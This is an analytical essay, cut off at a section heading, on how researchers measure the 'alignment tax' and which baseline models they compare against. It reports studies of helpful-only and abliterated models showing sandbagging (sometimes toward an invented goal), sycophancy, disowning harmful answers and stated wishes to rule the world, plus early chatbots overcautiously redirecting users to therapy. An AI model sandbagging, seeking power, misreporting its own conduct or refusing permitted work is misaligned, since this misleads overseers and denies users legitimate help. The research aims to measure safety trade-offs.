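Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train reasoning models in which a program rewards the model for a correct mathematical answer or for code that passes its tests. On every mathematics test they used, the trained model did better at k = 1, but the raw model overtook it as k grew. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva test,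 the raw model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Prompting didn't cause the raw model's lead. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same zero-shot prompt, which usually favours the trained one. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the lead either. They read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The raw model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

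"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find and less likely to try others. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Part of that drop comes from the trained model's output being less random, but making it as random as the raw model's did not close the gap.

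Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, extended what a model could solve. Their distilled model beat the raw one at every k.

In reply to Yue and colleagues, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a raw model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for raw models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause the narrowing. But the new ability may have come mostly from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. Their paper also left open whether much more RLVR could eventually overtake the raw model.

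A lead at large k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can pick the one working program out of 100, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses is worse off than a patient given one that is probably right.

### Did alignment cause these losses?

The pass@k loss is the easiest to judge. The reward in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments depended only on correct answers, so the training contained no human preferences and no refusals. A developer with no interest in safety would still use this training because it makes the first answer much better.

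Suppose the trained model in the made-up example also goes through safety training, and its pass@100 falls from 60.0% to 59.0%. The tax is 20.0 points when measured against the raw model, but only 1.0 point against a matched twin that had the same reasoning training. The other 19.0 points are a side effect of capability training, and using the raw model as the baseline wrongly attributes them to alignment.

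Some of the calibration loss has the same source. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLVR made models more confident on mathematics problems and worsened their already severe overconfidence. A raw model can also lose its calibration without further training. When Nakkiran and colleagues had raw models reason step by step through mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer to a problem was almost always right, but too many of the 50 attempts gave a different one.

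Ordinary benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, most score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train their models to guess.

The cause of the lost diversity is harder to identify. Liu attributes it to alignment, but the two Qwen models differ in everything Alibaba did after pretraining. Liu also tracked two other models through their training stages. In a model based on Mistral-7B, the single-cluster rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. In one based on Llama, it stayed at 0% after supervised fine-tuning and reached only 0.5% after DPO and RLVR. Out of 200 questions, the final rates amount to eight questions for the Mistral-based model and one for the Llama-based model. The training recipe clearly matters,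 but neither comparison separates the effect of learning to give helpful answers from that of learning to refuse harmful requests.

In West and Potts's tests of unpredictability, models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse. That could happen if developers train models to settle on one correct answer, which a leaderboard rewards and most customers want.

Much of the lost diversity is a real tax if alignment includes all training on human preferences, but if it means only safety training, these experiments hardly measure the tax. To measure the safety tax, researchers would need a matched pair of models, one with safety training and one without, that had both been through the same reasoning training. They would need to sample each model many times and leave out harmful requests, because a safe model should refuse those in much the same way every time.

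## What do published studies actually use as their "unaligned" model?

Many researchers avoid the problems of the raw model by starting from a later checkpoint that already follows instructions. But in several papers this checkpoint is a finished chatbot that its developer already trained to be helpful and harmless. The papers still call it "unaligned", "base" or "pre-trained", so readers have to check the experimental settings to find out which model the tax was measured against.

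General definitions of the tax don't specify a baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance from fine-tuning on safety data. It also calls the loss inevitable, which rules out a negative tax before any measurement.

### Finished chatbots as the baseline

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports the tax in a column headed "forgetting". This is the model's average score on five tests before alignment minus its average after alignment. The tests are MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

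Kim and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chat models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained on human preferences. They nonetheless describe their starting point as the "initial pre-trained model prior to alignment", which makes their method look like the pretrained-minus-aligned formula. West and Potts, who compared raw and aligned models, counted Meta's Llama-Instruct as aligned.

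Kim and colleagues trained both models further with DPO on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. They trained separately on helpfulness (43,835 comparisons) and harmlessness (42,537). The helpfulness data lowered Llama's average from 76.86 to 71.51, a tax of 5.35 points. Most of the loss came from IFEval, which fell from 80.55 to 70.68, and GSM8K, which fell from 84.91 to 76.27. The harmlessness data lowered Llama's average by 5.42 points. Qwen's average fell less, by 2.31 points for helpfulness and 1.49 for harmlessness.

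Llama lost the 5.35 points when a second team added another round of preference training. The 76.86 score already includes any loss or gain from Meta's own alignment. Calling the IFEval loss an alignment tax is also odd, since following instructions is much of what alignment training teaches. One possible cause of the loss is the age of the preference data, which compares answers from 2022 models. The better of two old answers may still be worse than what Llama would have written.

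Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) use Llama 2 Chat as the "unaligned baseline" in *Alignment for Honesty*, although Meta had taken it through five successive versions of alignment training. They are more open about their starting point, explaining that they mean unaligned "in terms of honesty", whatever other values the model has been trained on.

They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on 8,000 trivia questions to say "I don't know" when it couldn't answer reliably. To look for a tax, they gave it everyday requests such as summaries and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the baseline's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 and the two honest models at 8.61 and 8.56, so the tax was at most 0.06 points. This is reassuring but not surprising, because a request for a poem rarely calls for "I don't know".

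On TriviaQA, a harder test, the baseline answered 73.71% of questions correctly and the model with the best honesty score answered 68.88%, a tax of 4.83 points. Another of the honest models, which stated its confidence in words, scored 73.34%, a tax of 0.37 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained a control model on the same 8,000 questions, with the correct answers in place of "I don't know". It scored 71.47%, so fine-tuning on trivia lowered accuracy even without any honesty training. Measured against the control, the taxes of the two honest models become 2.59 and −1.87 points. The control doesn't exactly match the honest models, partly because the most honest one had several training examples for each question. But it shows why a drop from the previous checkpoint can't by itself be blamed on alignment. *SAVeR²* claims that subtracting a model's score from the earlier checkpoint's "directly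 attributes" lost reasoning to safety alignment, which is true only if other training of the same length would have left the score unchanged.

### Baselines from the middle of training

Other studies start from a model that is further from a finished product. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the tax as forgetting abilities learned in pretraining, but its baseline is OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already aligned ChatGPT, so the baseline had learned to imitate an aligned model's answers.

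In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues had the model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. They repeated this many times. Reading and translation scores kept falling as the reward rose. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a negative tax on those questions.

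*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from reasoning models. The main one, s1.1-32B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct that another team trained on worked solutions. That training raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.76 to 63.40. It also undid much of the safety training, raising the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

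Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier paper, contains long reasoning written for each question. The table shows the tax measured from their baseline and from the model before reasoning training.

| Safety data | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Tax from s1.1-32B | Tax from Qwen-32B-Instruct |
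|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8% | 30.91 | 8.27 |
| SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% | 7.09 | −15.55 |

With Qwen-32B-Instruct as the baseline, the gain from reasoning training is larger than the loss from SafeChain. Huang and colleagues' choice of baseline is better for their question, because they asked what safety training does to a model that can already reason. Their exact figures are less certain than the decimals suggest, since one of the three tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems. DirectRefusal's drop on that test from 40% to 13.33% is a drop from 12 correct answers to 4.

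Some studies use "alignment" for training that has nothing to do with safety. The baseline in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) was Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on 862 examples about company filings. The alignment step was a form of DPO on 549 pairs of answers, none of which taught the model to refuse anything. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was long and detailed, and the other was a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. In the rest, the preferred answer called the right software tool.

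The tax, averaged over eight runs that differed only in their random seed, was 0.55 points for extracting details from a filing, 3.52 for writing a tool call and 30.16 for sorting a request into one of five categories. In single runs, the tax for sorting ranged from about 17 to 45 points. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because its one-label answers are least like the long answers in the training pairs, but says that three tasks are too few to establish this.

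| Study | Baseline | Alignment step | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Positive for reading and translation |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | Fine-tuning to admit ignorance | 0.01 to 0.06 on a 10-point helpfulness scale; 0.37 to 4.83 points on trivia |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, a reasoning model | Fine-tuning on 1,000 safety examples | 7.09 or 30.91 points |
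| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO for helpfulness or harmlessness | 5.35 or 5.42 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO for helpfulness or harmlessness | 2.31 or 1.49 points |
| Yuan | Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning on company filings | DPO for detail and choice of tool | 0.55, 3.52 and 30.16 points |

### Marginal and total tax

Every figure in this table is a marginal tax, the loss from one more training step with one recipe. The total tax is the loss from all of a model's alignment. A marginal tax is useful to someone who has downloaded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and is thinking of adding a step, but it doesn't measure the total loss from Meta's alignment of the model.

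The total tax and the marginal tax of a later step can have opposite signs, because only the total tax includes gains from instruction tuning.

Marginal taxes do add up along a single line of training. If $M_0$ is the first model, $M_n$ the last, and S the score on one fixed test, then

$$S(M_0) - S(M_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ S(M_{k-1}) - S(M_k) \right]$$

Huang and colleagues' results can be added in this way. The step from Qwen-32B-Instruct to s1.1-32B has a "tax" of −22.64 points, SafeChain adds 7.09, and the sum is −15.55, as in their table. This sum is not a total alignment tax, because it includes reasoning training, which a developer would do anyway, and leaves out everything Alibaba did to turn its raw model into Qwen-32B-Instruct.

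Figures from different papers can't be added together, because the second study rarely starts from the model that the first one produced. Adding Yuan's 3.52 points to Kim and colleagues' 5.35 would combine results from different models and tests. Helpfulness ratings out of 10 are also in a different unit from the other results.

Even two losses reported in the same paper may not be additive. Kim and colleagues' runs for helpfulness and harmlessness started from the same Llama model and used the same tests. The runs lowered the score by 5.35 and 5.42 points, but training for both may not lower it by the sum, 10.77 points. The joint loss could be smaller if both runs made the model fail many of the same questions. This may have happened on GSM8K, where the helpfulness run lowered the score by 8.64 points and the harmlessness run lowered it by 8.34. The joint loss could also be larger than the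 sum if the two kinds of training conflict. Measuring it would require a run with both kinds of data.

When a model already has safety training, the marginal tax of adding more is not reliably small. The model may have little left to learn, so that a light extra step hardly changes it, or the step may disturb a balance that the original developer tuned carefully with far more data.

### How a crude recipe inflates the tax

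If a better training method achieves the same alignment with less damage, then alignment didn't require the extra damage. Kim and colleagues' remedy is an example. They kept only 5% of the comparisons, dropping pairs if the original model already strongly favoured one answer, the two answers differed greatly in length, or the wording resembled their general tests.

The alignment score is the percentage of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other. The table shows the results for Llama with the helpfulness data.

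| Training data | Alignment gain | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 3.76 | 5.35 |
| Random 5% | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Selected 5% | 4.61 | 0.86 |

Training on the selected data produced more alignment than training on the full set, with less than a sixth of the tax. Training on a smaller random sample removed more than half of the tax and kept most of the gain. Kim and colleagues also sorted the comparisons into five equal groups by how strongly the original model favoured one answer, with extra weight on cases where it already agreed with the human judges. The tax was 0.08 points after training on the lowest-risk group and 3.48 points after training on the highest-risk group. They used part of the general test data to select comparisons and tune the method, so the reduction in tax may be smaller on unrelated tests.

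Lin and colleagues reduced the tax after training by averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF, using different proportions for different layers. When they applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model trained with DPO, its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. Its answers also beat GPT-4's 9.32% of the time, up from 8.10%, so at least this part of the lost performance had not improved alignment.

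The simplest method can reduce accuracy the most. When Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt that allowed Llama 2 Chat to say it couldn't answer, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 9.01 points. The version that stated its confidence in words lost 0.37 points. It also scored higher on honesty, 74.12 against 60.64, on a measure that rewards declining questions the model would get wrong and still answering those it would get right.

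DirectRefusal is crude in a different way, because all its examples are harmful questions with the same brief reasoning, and the model may have learned from them to think less about everything. Brevity alone is probably not the problem, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of their other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only about 1 point. They suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the style was already familiar.

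Crude scoring can inflate the tax too. Partway through training, Yuan's model began to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Its average accuracy at extracting details was 61.6% under strict matching, but 98.8% when Yuan counted the two forms as the same answer.

### Measuring the loss at a fixed safety level

SafeChain's alignment tax of 7.09 points is far smaller than DirectRefusal's 30.91, but the two models are not equally safe. The SafeChain model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions, compared with 0.8% for the DirectRefusal model.

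Canale proposes that a study of the burden of alignment should state four things:

- the reference state, which is the model that training starts from
- the alignment method
- the resource being counted, such as training examples, computing power or lost capability
- the safety target, which is a particular test and the highest failure rate that the developer will accept on it

The alignment tax is then the capability lost in bringing the model to the target. Write R for the reference model, $A_m$ for the model that method m produces when it reaches the target, v for the failure rate and ε for the highest acceptable rate:

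$$\text{tax}_m(\varepsilon) = S(R) - S(A_m), \quad \text{where } v(A_m) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the target is at most 10% harmful answers. DirectRefusal reaches it with s1.1-32B, but its tax at that target is unknown because training continued until the rate was 0.8%. The model might have passed 10% much earlier, with less damage. SafeChain never reaches the target in this experiment, so its 7.09 points can't count as a lower tax for reaching it.

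Another result from Huang and colleagues shows especially clearly why a target is needed. When they trained LIMO32B, a third reasoning model, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8.08 points while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Subtracting the GPQA scores as usual gives a tax of 8.08 points, even though the model did not become safer.

A failure rate alone would be a poor target, since a model can reach zero by refusing everything. Canale adds a limit on refusals of harmless requests and a limit on lost capability. He also recommends training on different kinds of attack from those in the test, so the model doesn't just learn to pass the test. He keeps the sign of the capability change, so a capability gain from alignment counts as a negative tax.

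Canale has not yet measured the tax in this way. His two experiments count the training needed to reach a target, and consider capability only by requiring that accuracy fall by no more than 2 points. One of them shows why the definition has to include the method. In it, he reanalysed another team's data on small text classifiers trained to resist attacks. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%. All the classifiers in his main analysis reached it when trained against a strong attack. When trained against a weaker attack, no classifier of any size reached it, and the lowest attack success rates were still 15% to 35%.

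Measuring a tax at a fixed safety level would take little more work than the existing experiments. Huang and colleagues' safety training runs on s1.1-32B each took 15 minutes or less on eight GPUs. Researchers could save copies of the model at intervals during those runs and test each copy for reasoning and harmful answers. The results would show how much reasoning ability the model had lost when it first reached a given safety level.

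## Is a helpful-only model the right baseline?

A helpful-only model seems to avoid the main problems with the other training-stage baselines. Unlike a raw pretrained model, it follows instructions, so a tester can give it and the finished HHH model the same requests in the same chat format. It also has no refusal training, which in a finished chatbot would hide part of the performance loss. If the two models differ only in harmlessness training, the difference between their scores is the performance lost to that training.

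This is also the tax that matters most in arguments about competition, since a rival that skips safety work would still train its model to follow instructions. If "alignment" means only harmlessness training, a perfect helpful-only model differs from the aligned model only in lacking that training.

Some real helpful-only models still refuse requests, and others have developed new faults. A model's problems depend partly on how its developer made it.

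### Leaving harmlessness training out

The more direct method is to train without any harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues could do this in 2022 because they had collected two separate sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, contractors asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, so the developers knew what to train against. Training only on the first set produced a helpful-only model.

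The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were much less harmful and still very helpful. The two goals did conflict, though: when Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only one kind of comparison, it did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on helpfulness, for example, tended to favour the more harmful answer.

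The conflict also affected some of Bai and colleagues' early chatbots, which told users to seek therapy or other professional help whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these models too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. Their data also showed the models what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request would look like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so at least some of the lost usefulness came from the mix of training prompts.

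Larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. These figures measure how well reward models predict human choices, not the tax on a chatbot's performance.

Leaving out the refusal data raises the same question as building any matched twin, which is what data should replace it. It can also require a second training run, because a version of the model from before refusal training may not exist, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

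### Training refusals away

The other method is to fine-tune the finished HHH model on examples of compliance, often adding reinforcement learning that rewards compliance. Some people instead edit the weights directly to weaken whatever produces refusals, a technique called abliteration.

A model made this way has had harmlessness training and then more training to reverse its effects. Suppose the harmlessness training removed some of the model's chemistry knowledge. Training it to comply with requests will not restore that knowledge, so the HHH model and the helpful-only model will both fail questions that require it, and subtracting one score from the other will not show the loss. A model that never had harmlessness training would still answer those questions correctly, so the tax measured against it would be higher.

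In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both support AI safety research, examined what else this kind of training does. They began with five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The other two were Jinx-32B (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The team tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow causes bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. They also tested for sycophancy, here meaning a readiness to agree with users who describe delusions, and for sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability.

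| Helpful-only model | Main faults |
|---|---|
| Jinx-32B | Frequent and sometimes extreme emergent misalignment; disowned its harmful answers when asked about them; agreed with delusions |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Some emergent misalignment; agreed with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional emergent misalignment; agreed with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often refused harmful requests; disowned its harmful answers when asked about them |
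| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sometimes refused harmful requests; agreed with delusions; sandbagged more than the HHH version |

The models were misaligned in different ways. Jinx advised users to take dangerous or criminal actions and wrote that it wanted to rule the world. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 mostly wrote that it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

Most of the models also complied with harmful requests when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A pure helpful-only model should obey that instruction too.

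The sandbagging test consisted of easy arithmetic, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt. The HHH version of Opus 4.5 often identified the setup as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This result is a poor reason to distrust its score on an ordinary arithmetic test with no such goal, but it shows that the two versions differ in more than refusals.

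Removing refusals can also leave other trained restrictions in place. The team asked Qwen models about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. With reasoning turned on, the original Qwen3.5 followed the party's framing in 72.5% of its responses and refused in another 21%. The abliterated version never refused, but 96.5% of its answers followed the party's framing. A tester who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the edit had removed the restrictions.

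Developers have not published how they made most of these models, so the team could not trace the faults to particular training choices. The team therefore trained its own models.

### Did the anti-refusal training cause the faults?

The team started with Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had all already had HHH training. They fine-tuned each model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to train the same behavior. They mixed in math problems to maintain the models' general abilities.

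Many of the same faults appeared. Both the Haiku and Qwen models showed some emergent misalignment, which generally increased during training. They often disowned their harmful answers when questioned, agreed too readily with users, and complied with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them not to.

Any further training might have changed the models' behavior, so as a control the team repeated the supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance examples. The control models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no extreme misalignment. This is good evidence that the compliance data caused the change, at least in the supervised stage.

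In a small experiment, the team also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three different models' answers to the same harmful prompts, and the amount of emergent misalignment depended on which model wrote the answers. They describe this work as preliminary. If the result holds up, two developers could remove refusals from the same model and get noticeably different baselines.

Later training can also affect how misaligned a helpful-only model becomes. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong information or insecure code, and the resulting emergent misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. An HHH model and its helpful-only counterpart may therefore respond differently to the same later training, which is a problem for anyone who plans to fine-tune both before testing them.

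Starting from a raw model does not reliably avoid these problems, even though it has no refusal training to remove. The team used only harmless mathematics conversations to teach several openly available raw models to follow instructions. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests without being trained to, probably because of text in their pretraining data. Adding compliance training to raw models also often produced more emergent misalignment than starting from an HHH model.

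This weakens the case for the first method. Leaving harmlessness data out of the later training doesn't guarantee a model without refusals, because the raw model may already refuse some requests.

### How far character training repairs the models

The team thought the faults came from shallow training, which taught the models to comply with harmful requests without giving them a consistent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a good helpful-only model behaves, and trained the models on conversations about it as well as on the compliance and mathematics data. They also trained some models on generated documents based on the constitution, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

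Character training helped with most of the faults. The models still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they showed less emergent misalignment, disowned fewer of their answers and were better at following system prompt instructions to be harmless. The Qwen models also gave fewer censored answers. To check whether the misalignment had only become harder to trigger, the team sent harmful requests before asking about power-seeking. This made the models with document training slightly more misaligned, but they remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models.

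Sycophancy remained, even though the team had trained against it. The models with document training also sandbagged significantly more than the HHH models. They occasionally did so when nobody had given them a goal to protect, and their reasoning then referred to an invented goal, such as being deployed. Sandbagging without a given goal is worse for a tax measurement than the sandbagging in Opus 4.5, because it could lower the baseline's score on an ordinary test.

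The helpful-only models were also less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked an unrelated question, the HHH models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. Human judges who prefer sympathetic answers would rate the HHH model higher, so the alignment tax measured from their ratings would be negative for a reason that has little to do with refusals.

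The team's results show that a developer can make a much better helpful-only model than simple anti-refusal training produces. But the developer must specify many of the desired behaviours one by one, and each choice changes the baseline a little.

### The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic makes helpful-only models mainly to test for dangerous abilities, because an HHH model may refuse the test and look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a check on whether these tests had underestimated Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time.

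Anthropic had another Claude model grade 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 working on biology tests. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a set threshold, eight of which came from the helpful-only version. In six of those eight, the model considered refusing in its written reasoning before deciding to make a full effort. In the other two, it wrote that it intended not to try too hard at one part of the task because of the possible harm.

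Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have affected its conclusions much. The model's doubts did not seem to make its work materially worse, and it was generally quick to point out the work's limitations. Some of the most important tests also involved harmless tasks, which gave it no reason to hold back. These arguments are sensible, and eight transcripts out of 1,700 is few. But a grader that reads transcripts can miss poor effort that leaves no trace in the text, so the eight cases are not a reliable estimate of how often the model held back.

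Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of each version, looking for changes in behaviour. Like Mythos 5, the helpful-only version had a very low rate of taking misaligned actions on its own initiative. One of the largest changes was that the model became less consistent. It would write that helping with a harmful request was inappropriate and then help anyway. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows team saw something similar in Sonnet 4.5, which disowned its harmful answers afterwards. In both cases, training had changed the model's behaviour more than its stated values.

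None of this measures Mythos 5's alignment tax. The helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the final model, and Anthropic did not directly compare the two models' performance, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. If the final model did better on some task, the extra training might be the reason.

Using several snapshots creates another problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several helpful-only and HHH snapshots, which had different strengths, and taking the highest score from any of them. This is a cautious way to look for danger, but it would exaggerate a tax. Suppose three helpful-only snapshots score 68, 70 and 72, and the final HHH model scores 70. The tax is zero against their average but 2 points against the best snapshot, which may only have been lucky.

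### What the defects do to the measured tax

A helpful-only model's own shortcomings change the measured tax, as do those of any baseline other than the matched twin. If the model scores three points below an ideal helpful-only model, the measured tax is three points too low.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an HHH model refuses 5% of a set of legitimate biology questions because they look dangerous, and answers 80% of the rest correctly, for a score of 76.0. The table gives the model's alignment tax against four possible helpful-only baselines, assuming the refused questions are as hard as the others.

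| Helpful-only baseline | Questions refused | Accuracy on the rest | Score | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 80% | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| Some refusals left | 2% | 80% | 78.4 | 2.4 |
| Some refusals left, slight damage | 2% | 78% | 76.4 | 0.4 |
| Some refusals left, more damage | 2% | 77% | 75.5 | −0.5 |

The HHH model is the same in every row. Leftover refusals lower the measured tax by 1.6 points, and a three-point loss in accuracy from the anti-refusal training is enough to make it negative. A developer who saw only the last row might conclude that harmlessness training had improved the model's accuracy in biology.

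A helpful-only baseline can also make the measured tax too high. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows team mixed mathematics problems into their training, which could improve a helpful-only model's mathematics and so raise the baseline on a mathematics test.

Bowen and colleagues expect a model without mitigations to be at least about as capable as the finished model in areas where neither refuses. If it scores much lower on an uncontroversial test, removing refusals may have damaged it. But rejecting every helpful-only model that scores lower than its HHH counterpart would be a mistake, because harmlessness training might sometimes improve a model, and a tester who rejected all such cases would never find a negative tax.

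A better check is to use the team's control. The tester trains the HHH model further on harmless data, matching the amount of data used in the helpful-only model's anti-refusal training, and compares the helpful-only model with that control. Any loss from extra training alone should then affect both scores. Damage specific to the compliance data would remain, so the tester should also report how often each model refused and how accurate it was when it answered.

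The choice of tasks also matters, because the tax should count only losses on legitimate ones. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one by itself, and the fully trained model refused. Subtracting the scores would count everything the helpful-only model achieved as a tax, even though the purpose of the training was to produce that refusal. The legitimate tasks should include requests that resemble harmful ones, since an overcautious model is most likely to fail on those.

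### What the comparison leaves out

Comparison with even an ideal helpful-only model shows only part of the performance lost to alignment, because any loss that both models share cancels out. If human-preference training makes both models' answers less varied or their confidence less accurate, the measured tax will not include those losses. It will also omit any losses from honesty training that both models received, and any useful knowledge that both lack because the developer filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining text.

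The comparison also leaves out deployment safeguards, which separate Mythos 5 from Fable 5, the version that Anthropic released to the public.

Whether these omissions matter depends on how the measurement will be used. A developer choosing how much refusal data to use doesn't need to know the alignment tax of helpfulness training, because it will do that training either way. Someone estimating the total tax of making AI safe would underestimate it with this baseline, and the error could grow as developers move safety work into pretraining, which both models share.

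### Who has a helpful-only model?

The companies that build the most capable models have the best opportunity to make this comparison. Anthropic regularly makes helpful-only versions, and reported results for a helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 as recently as September 2026. OpenAI has made them too, as its o3-mini experiment shows. In a late 2025 comparison of eight developers' safety testing, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, mentioned helpful-only versions only for Anthropic. This doesn't mean the others have no such models, because companies describe their methods unevenly.

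Developers have often described such models vaguely. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they praised OpenAI for comparing its o1 model before and after safety measures. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but had not defined the term or reported how often they refused. Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. An alignment tax measured against Meta's models would have left out some of the performance lost to refusals, and readers who trusted the label would not have known.

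Companies have good reason to keep these models private, since a helpful-only version of a very capable model would assist anyone who stole it. At the time of Bowen and colleagues' review, independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safety measures in place. Access has since improved at least at Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that it lets external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. These evaluators mainly look for dangerous abilities, but they could run ordinary benchmarks on the same pair of models.

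Other researchers have to use models with public weights. They can download a helpful-only model such as Jinx-32B and compare it with Qwen3-32B, though Jinx's misalignment makes it a poor choice for anything beyond simple factual tests. A cleaner approach is to train two copies of a raw model, one with harmlessness data and one without, much as Yoon and colleagues did. Some raw models refuse harmful requests even after training only on mathematics, so researchers should test the copy trained without harmlessness data for refusals before treating it as helpful-only.

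## What does switching off a model's safeguards reveal?

Deployment safeguards, which a helpful-only baseline leaves out, are the easiest part of an alignment tax to isolate because a developer can test the same weights with the safeguards on and off. This avoids training a second model and the risk of damaging it in the process.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public form, has classifiers that hand requests on dangerous subjects to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, available only to a small group of vetted partners, has some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic's published test scores for Mythos 5 come from the model with its safeguards off, so Mythos 5 can serve as the baseline and Fable 5 as the aligned system.

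The model has had the same alignment training whether its safeguards are on or off, so any loss from that training cancels out and the difference in scores measures only the tax of the safeguards. Including the tax of harmlessness training would require a score from the helpful-only Mythos 5.

### How the fallback works

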